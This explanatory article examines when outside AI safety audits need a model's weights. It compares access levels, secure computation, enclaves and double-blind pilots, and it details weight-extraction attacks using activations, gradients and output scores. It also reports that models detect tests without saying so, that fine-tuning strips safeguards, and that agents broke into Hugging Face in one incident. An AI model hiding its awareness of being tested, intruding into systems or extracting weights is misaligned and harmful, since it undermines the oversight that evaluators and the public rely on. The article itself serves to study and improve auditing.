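# Safety assessments that require unrestricted access to model weights

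## What does it mean for a safety assessment to need the weights?

A large language model is a program that contains a huge set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well, and almost everything the trained model can do depends on them. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) can run, copy and change the model.

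Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication. A layer takes in a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*, and passes the result to the next layer after some further operations. These lists of numbers are the model's activations, and they change with each input while *W* stays the same. Training also needs gradients. If *L* measures how wrong the model's output is, the gradient ∂*L*/∂*W* gives the change in *L* for a small change in each weight. One step of training replaces *W* with *W* − η·∂*L*/∂*W*, where η is a small step size. Fine-tuning repeats this step on a smaller, chosen set of data.

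An outside safety assessment is a test of a model by an organisation other than its developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, lists the usual subjects: whether the model could help someone cause large-scale harm, whether it tends to deceive, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and how much it helps a malicious person with a real task. Some of these tests are quick. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026 (miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*). The case for involving outsiders is familiar from accounting and food safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to the poor record of companies in other industries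 that checked their own work.

Outside testers rarely get much access to a model's internals. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the deepest access that OpenAI reported giving any outside tester of GPT-5 was an interface to a version with no safety filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. That access is useful, but it still only lets testers send prompts and read replies.

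### Why developers guard the weights

The most obvious reason to protect a model's weights is that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets many of its abilities without paying. The thief can also run the model without the safeguards the developer puts around its commercial product, so theft endangers the public as well as hurting the developer.

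Developers are not yet good at preventing this. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for the security of model weights. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below. At that level a company can withstand ordinary cyberattacks but probably not a determined state. *חשש בארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site ynet, found no sign in the same report that anyone had stolen either company's models. It adds that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

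The scale comes from RAND (2024), which lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. Its first recommendations include keeping every copy on a small number of closely watched systems and reducing the number of people with access. Letting an auditor take a copy away conflicts with both recommendations.

Model weights shared with outside researchers have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent without an attacker having to break into Meta. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure and attribute it to a mix of human error, technical error and weak protection.

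### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than prompts and replies. They compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester can find failures by querying it but cannot show that none remain. Safety training can also hide an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. A tester who only sends prompts may never learn that the model has the hidden ability.

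Later work on access builds on that paper. The most detailed, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), sorts the methods an evaluator might use into three depths. The right-hand column below adds one test that each depth makes possible.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model, including early versions and versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | Put a set of virology questions to a version that does not refuse, and grade the answers |
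| Grey-box | See the probability of each possible next word and some activations; fine-tune on custom data; change how the model picks its words | Calculate how likely one particular harmful answer is |
| White-box | See and change all activations, gradients and raw output scores; fine-tune towards any chosen objective; test the safety filters on their own | Look in the activations for signs that the model recognises a test |

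The grey-box example shows what a little extra access buys. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need tens of thousands of samples to be fairly sure of seeing it. A tester who can see the probability of each word, given the words before it, multiplies them together and has the chance of that answer after a single run. (This only works for a wording that the tester has thought of.)

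Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. They don't always write this in their reasoning, so a tester with white-box access can look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and looks for a particular concept. Anthropic used probes and a related tool on its own model, Mythos Preview, and found unwritten awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). A black-box tester would have had only the 0.8% figure. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to be able to run such tests themselves. Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

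Charnock and colleagues also define three overall levels that combine depth of access with information and time. Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, Level 2 is a selection of grey-box methods with more substantial information, and Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Levels 1 and 2 allow at least 20 business days, and Level 3 allows more. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 today.

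Deeper access does not always improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the target model each could see, starting with the answer alone, then adding the output scores, then the hidden layers one by one. Extra queries and a bigger auditing network helped more than extra access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive, however, for catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input. The task closest to the concerns here was spotting lies by four large language models, where only the first hidden layer made a crucial difference. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the auditing network's training. These are simulated audits, and two of the three use tiny models, so the results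 are weak evidence of what a skilled human team could do with more access. They are still a reason for anyone requesting deeper access to specify which test it is for.

### Seeing inside a model is less than holding it

The white-box row of the table has no entry for the weights because Charnock and colleagues don't include them in white-box access. Their list covers only activations, gradients, output scores, fine-tuning and filters. An evaluator could have all of these through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

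Other authors use "white-box" more broadly. Brundage and colleagues define white-box access as full visibility into the weights, architecture and training data. Hurel and colleagues adopt Charnock's three levels but describe the third as including the weights, which the original does not. So a developer who promises "white-box access" may not be promising access to the weights.

Casper and colleagues define their terms most carefully. They count access to the weights as part of white-box access, and they coined "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors indirectly run any process they like on the model but not copy its parameters. Their summary table shows which techniques each level of access allows. Ten of the techniques work on the model itself, from simple test questions to fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms, and all ten are ticked for both white-box and de facto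 white-box access. The two columns differ only in the row for copying system parameters.

The tick marks in the de facto column assume a hypothetical interface that can run any test an auditor thinks of. With such an interface, no assessment would need the weights, since copying them is not a test. But Casper and colleagues call designing one with the required flexibility and security an open area of research. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* more recently proposes combining secure enclaves (hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory) with a standard interface for internal signals, but that interface has yet to be implemented and tested.

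An auditor who can see a model's computations without holding its weights may still be able to recover them. If an interface shows the auditor both *x* and *Wx* for the layer that multiplies *x* by *W*, each pair gives a set of linear equations in *W*. For a matrix with *n* columns, *n* linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for every weight. Casper and colleagues warn that such products may allow an auditor to reconstruct parameters, while a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share. A rule that no weights may leave the building could therefore block safe sharing and still fail to prevent reconstruction.

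### Five freedoms in one file

Someone with a copy of the weights has several freedoms, and an intermediary might grant only some of them. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what kinds of access the research relied on. Their classification treats reading a model's parameters and modifying them as separate permissions.

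Read access to the parameters lets an auditor study them directly, for instance by comparing two versions of a model. It is also the most obvious route to theft. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to model internals as a high risk for both theft and accidental exposure.

Someone can have permission to change a model's parameters (write access) without permission to read them, and vice versa. As Bucknall and Trager point out, a researcher can set part of a model to zero and see what stops working without knowing the original values. Commercial fine-tuning services similarly let customers change a model's weights by sending data, without showing them the weights. Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest type overall, because a person who can alter a model can remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. The risk is much smaller if that person can change only a disposable copy.

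Auditors with a copy of the weights on their own machines can run code that the developer hasn't reviewed, so if one analysis fails, they can try another the same day. The only outside investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was far more restricted. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. Published research suggests that the freedom to run unreviewed code matters a lot in some fields. Of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) that Bucknall and Trager collected, none relied solely on a developer's interface, compared with a third of the 15 papers on evaluation.

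An auditor with the weights can also rent as much computing power as the budget allows, while one using an interface is limited by the developer's quotas and prices. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments through OpenAI's interface became expensive at the sample sizes needed for statistical analysis. Cost can still be an obstacle when the weights are available, though. Another researcher could not pursue a project on the largest open models because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complex.

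The last freedom is to keep a copy of the weights. An auditor who has one can repeat a test years later, try a newly discovered attack on an old model, or pass the model to a colleague who doubts the result. A developer could provide some of this by promising to keep old versions available, as Bucknall and Trager recommend, but the auditor would then depend on the developer to keep that promise. Because a copy remains usable without the developer's cooperation, this is also the one freedom that a developer cannot reliably take back.

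### Irreducible needs and engineering gaps

Many outside tests can run through a secure intermediary, which carries out an auditor's analysis on the weights without handing them over. Four kinds of assessment cannot run through any existing intermediary. In tamper-resistance tests, auditors attack the built-in safeguards of a model whose developer plans to publish the weights for download, using any change to the weights that a future user might make. In adversarial fine-tuning, they retrain a model to bring out harmful abilities, using as much data and computing power as a real attacker would. Weight-space analysis studies the weights themselves as data, sometimes without running the model. In exploratory interpretability, researchers look for the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, choosing each step based on the previous result.

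An assessment's need for the weights is irreducible if auditors would still have to hold a copy themselves even with the best possible intermediary. Society must then choose between trusting someone with a copy and going without the assessment. If such an intermediary would remove the need, the obstacle is an engineering gap that time and money can close.

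## Is any assessment impossible in principle without handing over the weights?

An auditor who can write down a whole test in advance and needs only a short answer never has to hold the weights. This follows from a theorem about secure computation, a branch of cryptography that lets people compute with data they refuse to show each other. The theorem doesn't limit how much computing the test would take, and secure computation cannot hide anything that the answer itself reveals. The second problem is harder because better engineering cannot fix it.

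### Computing with secret weights

Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without telling each other what they own. By 1986 Yao had a method for computing any function of two people's secrets. A year later, *How to Play Any Mental Game*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, extended the result to any number of participants, provided that most of them are honest. Full proofs did not appear until Goldreich's 1998 manuscript, *Secure Multi-Party Computation*.

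In an audit, the developer's secret is the set of weights *W* and the auditor's secret is a test set *D*. The audit is a function *f*(*W*, *D*) that both sides agree on. Suppose *f* runs the model on 1,000 questions and counts the correct answers. A computer can break this down into a very long series of additions and multiplications of single bits, where 1 + 1 = 0. The two sides then work through the series like this:

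1. The developer splits each bit *a* of the weights into two shares, *a* = *a*₁ + *a*₂. The share *a*₁ is a coin toss that the developer keeps, and *a*₂ goes to the auditor. Each share looks random on its own. The auditor splits the bits of the test set in the same way.
2. To add two secret bits, each side adds its own shares.
3. Multiplication is harder, because (*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*b*₁ + *b*₂) mixes shares that different people hold. The developer picks a random bit *c*₁ as its share of the product and prepares four possible values for the auditor's share, one for each combination of *a*₂ and *b*₂. The auditor collects the matching value through a technique called oblivious transfer, which hides the choice from the developer and the other three values from the auditor.
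4. At the end the developer sends its shares of the final count, and the auditor adds them to its own.

The auditor now has a number between 0 and 1,000, which takes 10 bits to store. A model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. The auditor has also received a file as big as the weights, but it is noise to anyone without the developer's shares.

The proof holds for any *f* that finishes within a known number of steps. The function *f* could fine-tune *W* for 10,000 steps before running the questions, since fine-tuning is only more addition and multiplication. It could also compare two versions of the weights or search the activations for a pattern.

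The steps above protect against a participant who follows the rules but tries to learn the other side's secrets. In Goldreich's manuscript, each side must also prove, without revealing its own secrets, that every message it sends follows the rules. The security proofs assume, as most cryptographers believe, that trapdoor permutations exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key).

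Some kinds of cheating remain possible. With only two participants, either can quit early, perhaps after learning the result but before the other does, so a developer who dislikes how an audit is going can walk out. With more participants, an honest majority can finish even if the others quit. A developer could therefore give shares of the weights to five institutions and let them run audits together. The audits would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, but any three of the institutions could collude to rebuild the model.

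A participant can also enter a false input. Goldreich notes that even a trusted third party could not prevent this unless the others can verify the inputs. A developer might enter a safer model than the one it sells. Handing over the weights does not solve the problem, because the developer could hand over the wrong file. In both cases, the auditor needs a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights and evidence that the commercial product runs on weights with the same fingerprint.

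### What code reveals and queries do not

Secure computation can let an auditor do much more than send prompts and read replies. A result about scrambled programs makes the difference precise.

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand it. Ideally, people who hold the rewritten program could learn only what they could learn by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. If this worked for every program, a developer could give auditors an obfuscated model to run on their own machines without revealing more about its workings than a customer can learn by using it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of a 2001 paper), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

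The core of the proof uses two small programs that share two secret strings, α and β, each *k* bits long. Program *C* outputs β when its input is α, and zeros for every other input. Program *D* takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 if not. A third program, *Z*, always outputs zeros. Anyone who has the code of *D* and of either *C* or *Z*, however scrambled, can tell which of the two they have in one step by feeding it to *D*, which outputs 1 for *C* and almost always 0 for *Z*.

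A person who can only send queries has no code to feed to *D*. *C* and *Z* both output zeros on every input that person is likely to try, and only guessing α would tell them apart. With *k* = 128, each guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. Barak and colleagues then merge *C* and *D* into a single program, so the result doesn't depend on having two.

They call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and nobody trains a language model to behave like *C*. But under standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the result holds even for constant-depth threshold circuits, which are simple neural networks with a fixed number of layers of units that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. A less artificial case is a planted backdoor that no realistic number of queries would find. Having the code offers no advantage over querying only when a function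 is simple enough to learn completely from queries.

A secure protocol can feed *C* to *D* without showing the auditor the code, because doing so is itself a computation that takes code as input and returns one bit. The theorem of Barak and colleagues therefore doesn't show that auditors must hold the weights. It counts against audits that rely on queries alone and against relying on scrambled copies to keep the weights safe, but not against having an intermediary run the auditor's program on the weights and return the answer.

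### When the answer contains the weights

Secure computation guarantees that participants learn only the value of the agreed function "and what is implied by it", in Goldreich's words. If that function returns the weights, *f*(*W*, *D*) = *W*, even a perfectly secure protocol gives them to the auditor. No developer would agree to that function, but some outputs that look like ordinary measurements also reveal the weights.

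Activations are one example. For a layer with a square matrix *W* of width 8,192, the auditor puts 8,192 inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix *X* and exports the outputs as a matrix *Y*. Then

*Y* = *WX*, and so *W* = *YX*⁻¹,

provided the inputs are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The exported activations determine all 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights. An auditor who is free to overwrite activations can make it even simpler by choosing an *X* with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In that case *Y* is *W*.

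The export contains exactly as many numbers as the layer, about 134 MB at 16 bits per number. The inputs are also easy to find. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text supplies one column of *X*, so a document of around 6,000 English words might be enough. Each run of the model produces an input and an output for every layer, so an auditor who exports them all needs hardly any more text to recover a hundred such layers than to recover one.

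Real activations come with rounding errors. If *E* is the error in the exported outputs, the auditor calculates

(*Y* + *E*)*X*⁻¹ = *W* + *EX*⁻¹.

When some of the inputs are nearly weighted sums of others, *X*⁻¹ contains very large numbers, and the error *EX*⁻¹ can be much larger than the weights. The auditor can reduce this error by collecting many more than 8,192 inputs and finding the *W* that fits them best, since random errors tend to average out. A thief also doesn't need a perfect copy. People routinely run open models with weights rounded to 4 bits, and these still work well. Rounding the exports more coarsely makes theft more laborious, but it doesn't guarantee that theft will fail.

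*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack showing that partly disguising a model's activations may do little to protect its weights. The attack targets a type of secure protocol that reveals the model's intermediate activations to the client in shuffled order. The attacker aligns the shuffled activations and then inverts the input matrix, as above. This takes at least four times as many queries as the model's width, or about 33,000 for a width of 8,192. The protocol's rounding errors help the attacker by producing slightly different versions of the same activations to compare. The stolen weights are also shuffled, but they still compute the same function.

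Exporting a summary of the activations is much safer. Suppose the auditor applies a probe, a list of 8,192 numbers *p*, and exports only the score *p*·*Wx* for each input *x*. Precise scores for 8,192 independent inputs reveal *p*ᵀ*W*, which has 8,192 numbers, 1/8,192 as many as the matrix. Recovering the whole layer would take 8,192 different probes. If the auditor exports only whether each score passes a threshold, each input reveals only one bit.

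### Gradients and output probabilities

Gradients can leak weights even faster than activations can. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt et al., 2018) studies the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input. A company might publish this gradient to show which parts of an image influenced a decision. For a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, the gradient is *w* itself, so a single query reveals the whole model.

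Their main theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of *h* units, each of which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero (a ReLU). The network computes

*f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* max(*Aᵢ*·*x*, 0),

where *Aᵢ* is the list of weights going into unit *i*. Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of inputs and inactive on the other. The gradient stays the same until the input crosses a boundary, and then it jumps by *wᵢAᵢ* or −*wᵢAᵢ*, which gives the weights of the unit responsible. The attacker moves along a straight line and finds the jumps by binary search, repeatedly halving the stretch in which a jump must lie. Once all *h* units have turned up, 2*h* further queries settle the plus and minus signs.

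The whole attack takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of *d* × *h*, where *d* is the number of input values (784 for the small images of handwritten digits that researchers often use). Gradients therefore reduce the number of queries by roughly a factor of *d*. In experiments on such images and on small colour photographs, Milli and colleagues also trained a copy to match the observed gradients, which took orders of magnitude fewer queries than training a copy on outputs.

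The paper leaves open whether its theorem extends to a network with even one more layer. But an auditor with gradients at every layer of a deep network would not need the theorem. If *y* = *Wx*, the gradient at *x* equals *W*ᵀ times the gradient at *y*, so exporting both gradients gives linear equations in *W*, just as exporting activations does.

Even a commercial interface that returns only the probabilities of the next word can leak some weights. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix with one row per vocabulary word to give each word a score. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, *h* is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Each list of scores therefore has 32,000 numbers but can vary in only 8,192 independent directions.

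Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack. They collected the scores for more than *h* random prompts and counted the independent directions, which gives the model's width. Because rounding errors add many faint false directions, they ranked the directions by strength and looked for the sharpest drop. On that LLaMA model they recovered the width to within 2. The same calculation gives the last matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

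The commercial interfaces that Carlini and colleagues attacked returned probabilities for only a few top words. But users could raise or lower the score of chosen words, and by doing this repeatedly the researchers reconstructed the full list of probabilities. They extracted the entire last matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and estimated that extracting the same matrix from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

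In the LLaMA model, the last matrix holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why earlier attacks, which did recover whole networks, fail on large language models. The models take words as input, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. They also contain attention and other components that those attacks can't handle, don't use ReLUs, are far bigger, and have outputs of limited precision. An interface that let auditors enter arbitrary activations and returned precise numbers would remove two of those obstacles, the discrete inputs and the imprecise outputs.

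Later attacks have got further under such generous conditions. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers the structure of feed-forward layers, which contain a large share of a language model's weights, when the attacker can choose a layer's inputs and read its raw outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a newer type of feed-forward block, isolated from the rest of the model. For comparison, it cites earlier work that extracted a ReLU network with 1.2 million weights. Several steps of the method in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) depend on gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers, and an ordinary interface provides none of these.

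*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recovering a complete model with billions of weights remained impractical. That is reassuring about interfaces that return text or a few probabilities, but not about an interface that exports the inputs and outputs of every layer. An ordinary computer can use those to quickly solve *Y* = *WX* for a weight matrix *W* of width 8,192.

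### How much data may leave

The operator of an intermediary can also limit how much data leaves it, which security engineers call egress control. A model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 200 GB. If the operator lets out at most 1 GB a day, a thief needs 200 days to remove a raw copy, which gives the operator time to notice.

The thief can shorten this delay, however, by copying a smaller file. Rounding the weights to 4 bits shrinks the file to 50 GB and the delay to 50 days. If the model is a fine-tuned version of one that anyone can download, the thief needs only the difference between the two, which may be much smaller.

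Distillation lets a thief copy many of a model's abilities without copying its weights, by training another model on its outputs. A cap based on the size of the weights doesn't protect against this, because text is compact. At around four bytes per token, 1 GB a day is about 250 million tokens, or 50 billion over 200 days. Hiding most of the word probabilities may not protect much either. Commercial interfaces typically reveal them only for the top few words (5 or 20, say), and *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) works out how much uncertainty this leaves at each word. It measures the copying of skills separately, because a closer match in probabilities doesn't always produce a more capable copy.

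Caps are far more effective when the audit needs only a small answer. At 1 kilobyte a day, sending out a raw copy of the 200 GB model would take more than 500,000 years. More generally, an output of *b* bits can multiply a thief's chance of guessing the weights correctly by at most 2ᵇ. For a 10-bit answer, that is a factor of 1,024 on a chance that was practically zero to begin with. The bound holds for any code the auditor runs, so the developer can rely on it without understanding the code.

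The developer has to count the bits properly. A test score with 15 decimal places can carry about 50 bits, and malicious code could hide pieces of the weights in the last digits. Rounding the score to a whole percentage leaves fewer than 7 bits.

Small answers can also reveal a large secret when combined. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved the classic result on this in 2003, for databases. In their setting, a database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people. Its curator answers questions such as "how many of these people have a 1?" and adds a small random error to each answer to protect privacy. Unless the errors are at least around √*n*, an attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database with not many more than *n* questions. For a million people, the errors would have to be about 1,000.

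Answers about a model narrow down its weights in a similar way, and an auditor can narrow them down efficiently by choosing each question after seeing the last answer. Sixteen yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, are enough to determine one 16-bit weight. But the model has 1.6 trillion secret bits, compared with the database's million, so yes-or-no answers won't reveal a whole model in any realistic audit. They could reveal something small and valuable, such as a compact fine-tuning update or part of a safety filter. A sensible limit therefore covers all the information released over the model's lifetime, including information given to different auditors who might pool their results.

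### Which needs are permanent?

Five questions help to decide whether an assessment's need for the weights is irreducible or an engineering gap.

| Question | Difficult case | Is the need permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output as informative as the weights? | The auditor must take away data that determine the weights | Yes |
| Can the auditor specify the analysis in advance? | Each step depends on what a person saw in the previous one | Only if the results seen along the way add up to the weights |
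| Must the auditor hide the method? | The developer cannot inspect the code | Only if the output must also be large |
| Do both sides trust the hardware? | One side suspects a flaw or a hidden way in | No, because cryptography can replace the hardware |
| Is the cost bearable? | The secure version is thousands of times slower | No, but the obstacle could last for years |

An analysis that nobody can plan in advance can still be done in steps. The two sides agree on one function, look at the result, and then agree on the next. But every intermediate result the researcher sees counts as output. A thousand charts of 100 kilobytes each come to 100 MB, which could hold about three quarters of the 8,192-wide layer if someone used the charts to smuggle out weights. Real charts would reveal far less, but a developer who relies on a worst-case limit has to count the full 100 MB.

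Auditors have good reasons to hide their methods from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer who sees the test questions could train on them, and that some questions contain dangerous information. It also cites Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as speed and steering-wheel position. But developers want assurance that auditors stay within agreed limits, and most proposals for secure auditing let the developer see the audit.

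In theory, the auditor can keep the method secret by making it an input. The agreed function then runs a secret program *P* on the weights for a fixed number of steps and returns the first 10 bits of the result. The developer never sees *P* and relies on the 10-bit limit to protect the weights. If *P* has to return gigabytes, the developer can't tell whether the output is a measurement or a copy of the weights, so either the auditor must reveal *P* or the developer must risk releasing the weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral third party who sees everything, but both sides would then have to trust that party with their secrets.

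Trust in hardware matters because secure hardware is currently the only pragmatic way to protect a running language model, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) expect that adapting one such system to the largest models will take significant engineering but no new foundational research. People who don't trust the chips can use cryptography instead if they can supply the extra computation it requires.

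Goldreich advises against using the general constructions in practice, and even specialised ones are slow. Fully homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a developer run a model on encrypted questions that only the auditor can decrypt. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing a 128-token prompt this way with Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, took 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times don't include generating a reply. Processing 1,000 such prompts would take the eight chips seven hours. Without encryption, a single H100 can process one in about a hundredth of a second, so encryption makes it roughly ten thousand times slower.

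Privacy-preserving computation is getting faster, however. On BERT-Base, a much smaller and older language model, You and colleagues cut the time on one A100 chip to 24.6 seconds, from the 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. For protocols that split the work between two servers, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, report speed-ups of 1.24 to 1.5 times over the previous best system. But they assume that both servers follow the rules and never share data, and by default they treat the weights as public. An audit of a closed model needs hidden weights and protection against cheating, both of which slow the computation down. Charnock and colleagues expect that privacy-preserving tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

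Fine-tuning would be harder still. When a developer runs a model on encrypted questions, the model's weights can stay unencrypted, so the multiplications take relatively little compute. After one training step on an auditor's encrypted data, the updated weights are encrypted too, and every later step has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other.

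## What can outside auditors do today without holding the weights?

Outside auditors can already put test questions to a closed model without showing them to its developer. They use a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip decrypts the data to process it, which takes far less computation than working on encrypted numbers, but both sides have to trust the chipmakers. Researchers have also used an enclave to examine the internal workings of a very large model, but anyone can download that model's weights.

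### How an enclave works

A cloud company that rents a computer to a customer could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one requested and send back made-up results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how enclaves guard against both risks.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, so a technician who reads the memory directly sees only encrypted data.

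Encryption would not help much if the software inside the enclave leaked data. An operating system that allowed remote logins, for example, would let an administrator copy everything. Auditors therefore rely on attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the hashes, and the auditor compares them with the hashes of the software both sides agreed on. If the developer had added a line that saved the auditor's questions to an outside disk, the hashes would not match, and the auditor would not send the questions.

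A dishonest operator might pass off an old report from an uncompromised machine as new. To prevent this, the auditor sends a random number that the new report has to include. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that only that enclave can read.

A hash means little unless the auditor knows which software produced it. Ideally the software is open source and builds identically on every computer, so anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. The lowest layers, inside the processor, are closed, so the auditor has to trust Intel or AMD for those. A cloud company could still cheat with the chip manufacturer's help, and Trask and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The guarantee therefore depends on the two companies having too little reason to collude.

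### A test that neither side could run alone

With PySyft, open-source software for arranging joint computations, a developer and an auditor can run a test like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it.
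3. If necessary, the developer provides a fake model with the same interface as the real one, so that the auditor can write and debug the test code.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the questions and the test code.
5. Each side reviews the code, but not the other side's weights or questions, and approves it. They also settle who will receive the results.
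6. The enclave runs the test and sends out the results, and its owner shuts it down.

The review can be difficult because the code may be secret too. The developer's code might reveal how the model works, and the auditor's might reveal how the test works. But if one side hides part of its code, the other can't check whether that part sends data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues point out that most such code consists of calls to public libraries such as PyTorch. The enclave can restrict hidden code to a list of approved functions, such as adding two arrays, that can't open a network connection. The other side then knows that the hidden code can't send data out directly. The code could still disguise data inside the results, so the enclave must also limit their size.

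### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, tried this procedure in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 chip, and the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

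*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the time. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol, prototyped on Amazon's cloud, for catching developers who have one model tested and sell another. An enclave signs the benchmark results and publishes them in a public registry, so users can check that they are talking to a model that passed the audit.

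Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the first test with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outsiders tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight closed model, inside an enclave on Google's cloud. The machine had a single H100 with 80 GB of memory.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, first tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts, which AVERI chose from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

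OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which neither OpenMined nor AVERI could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies. AVERI's staff encrypted their prompts, decrypted the replies and graded them. Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety.

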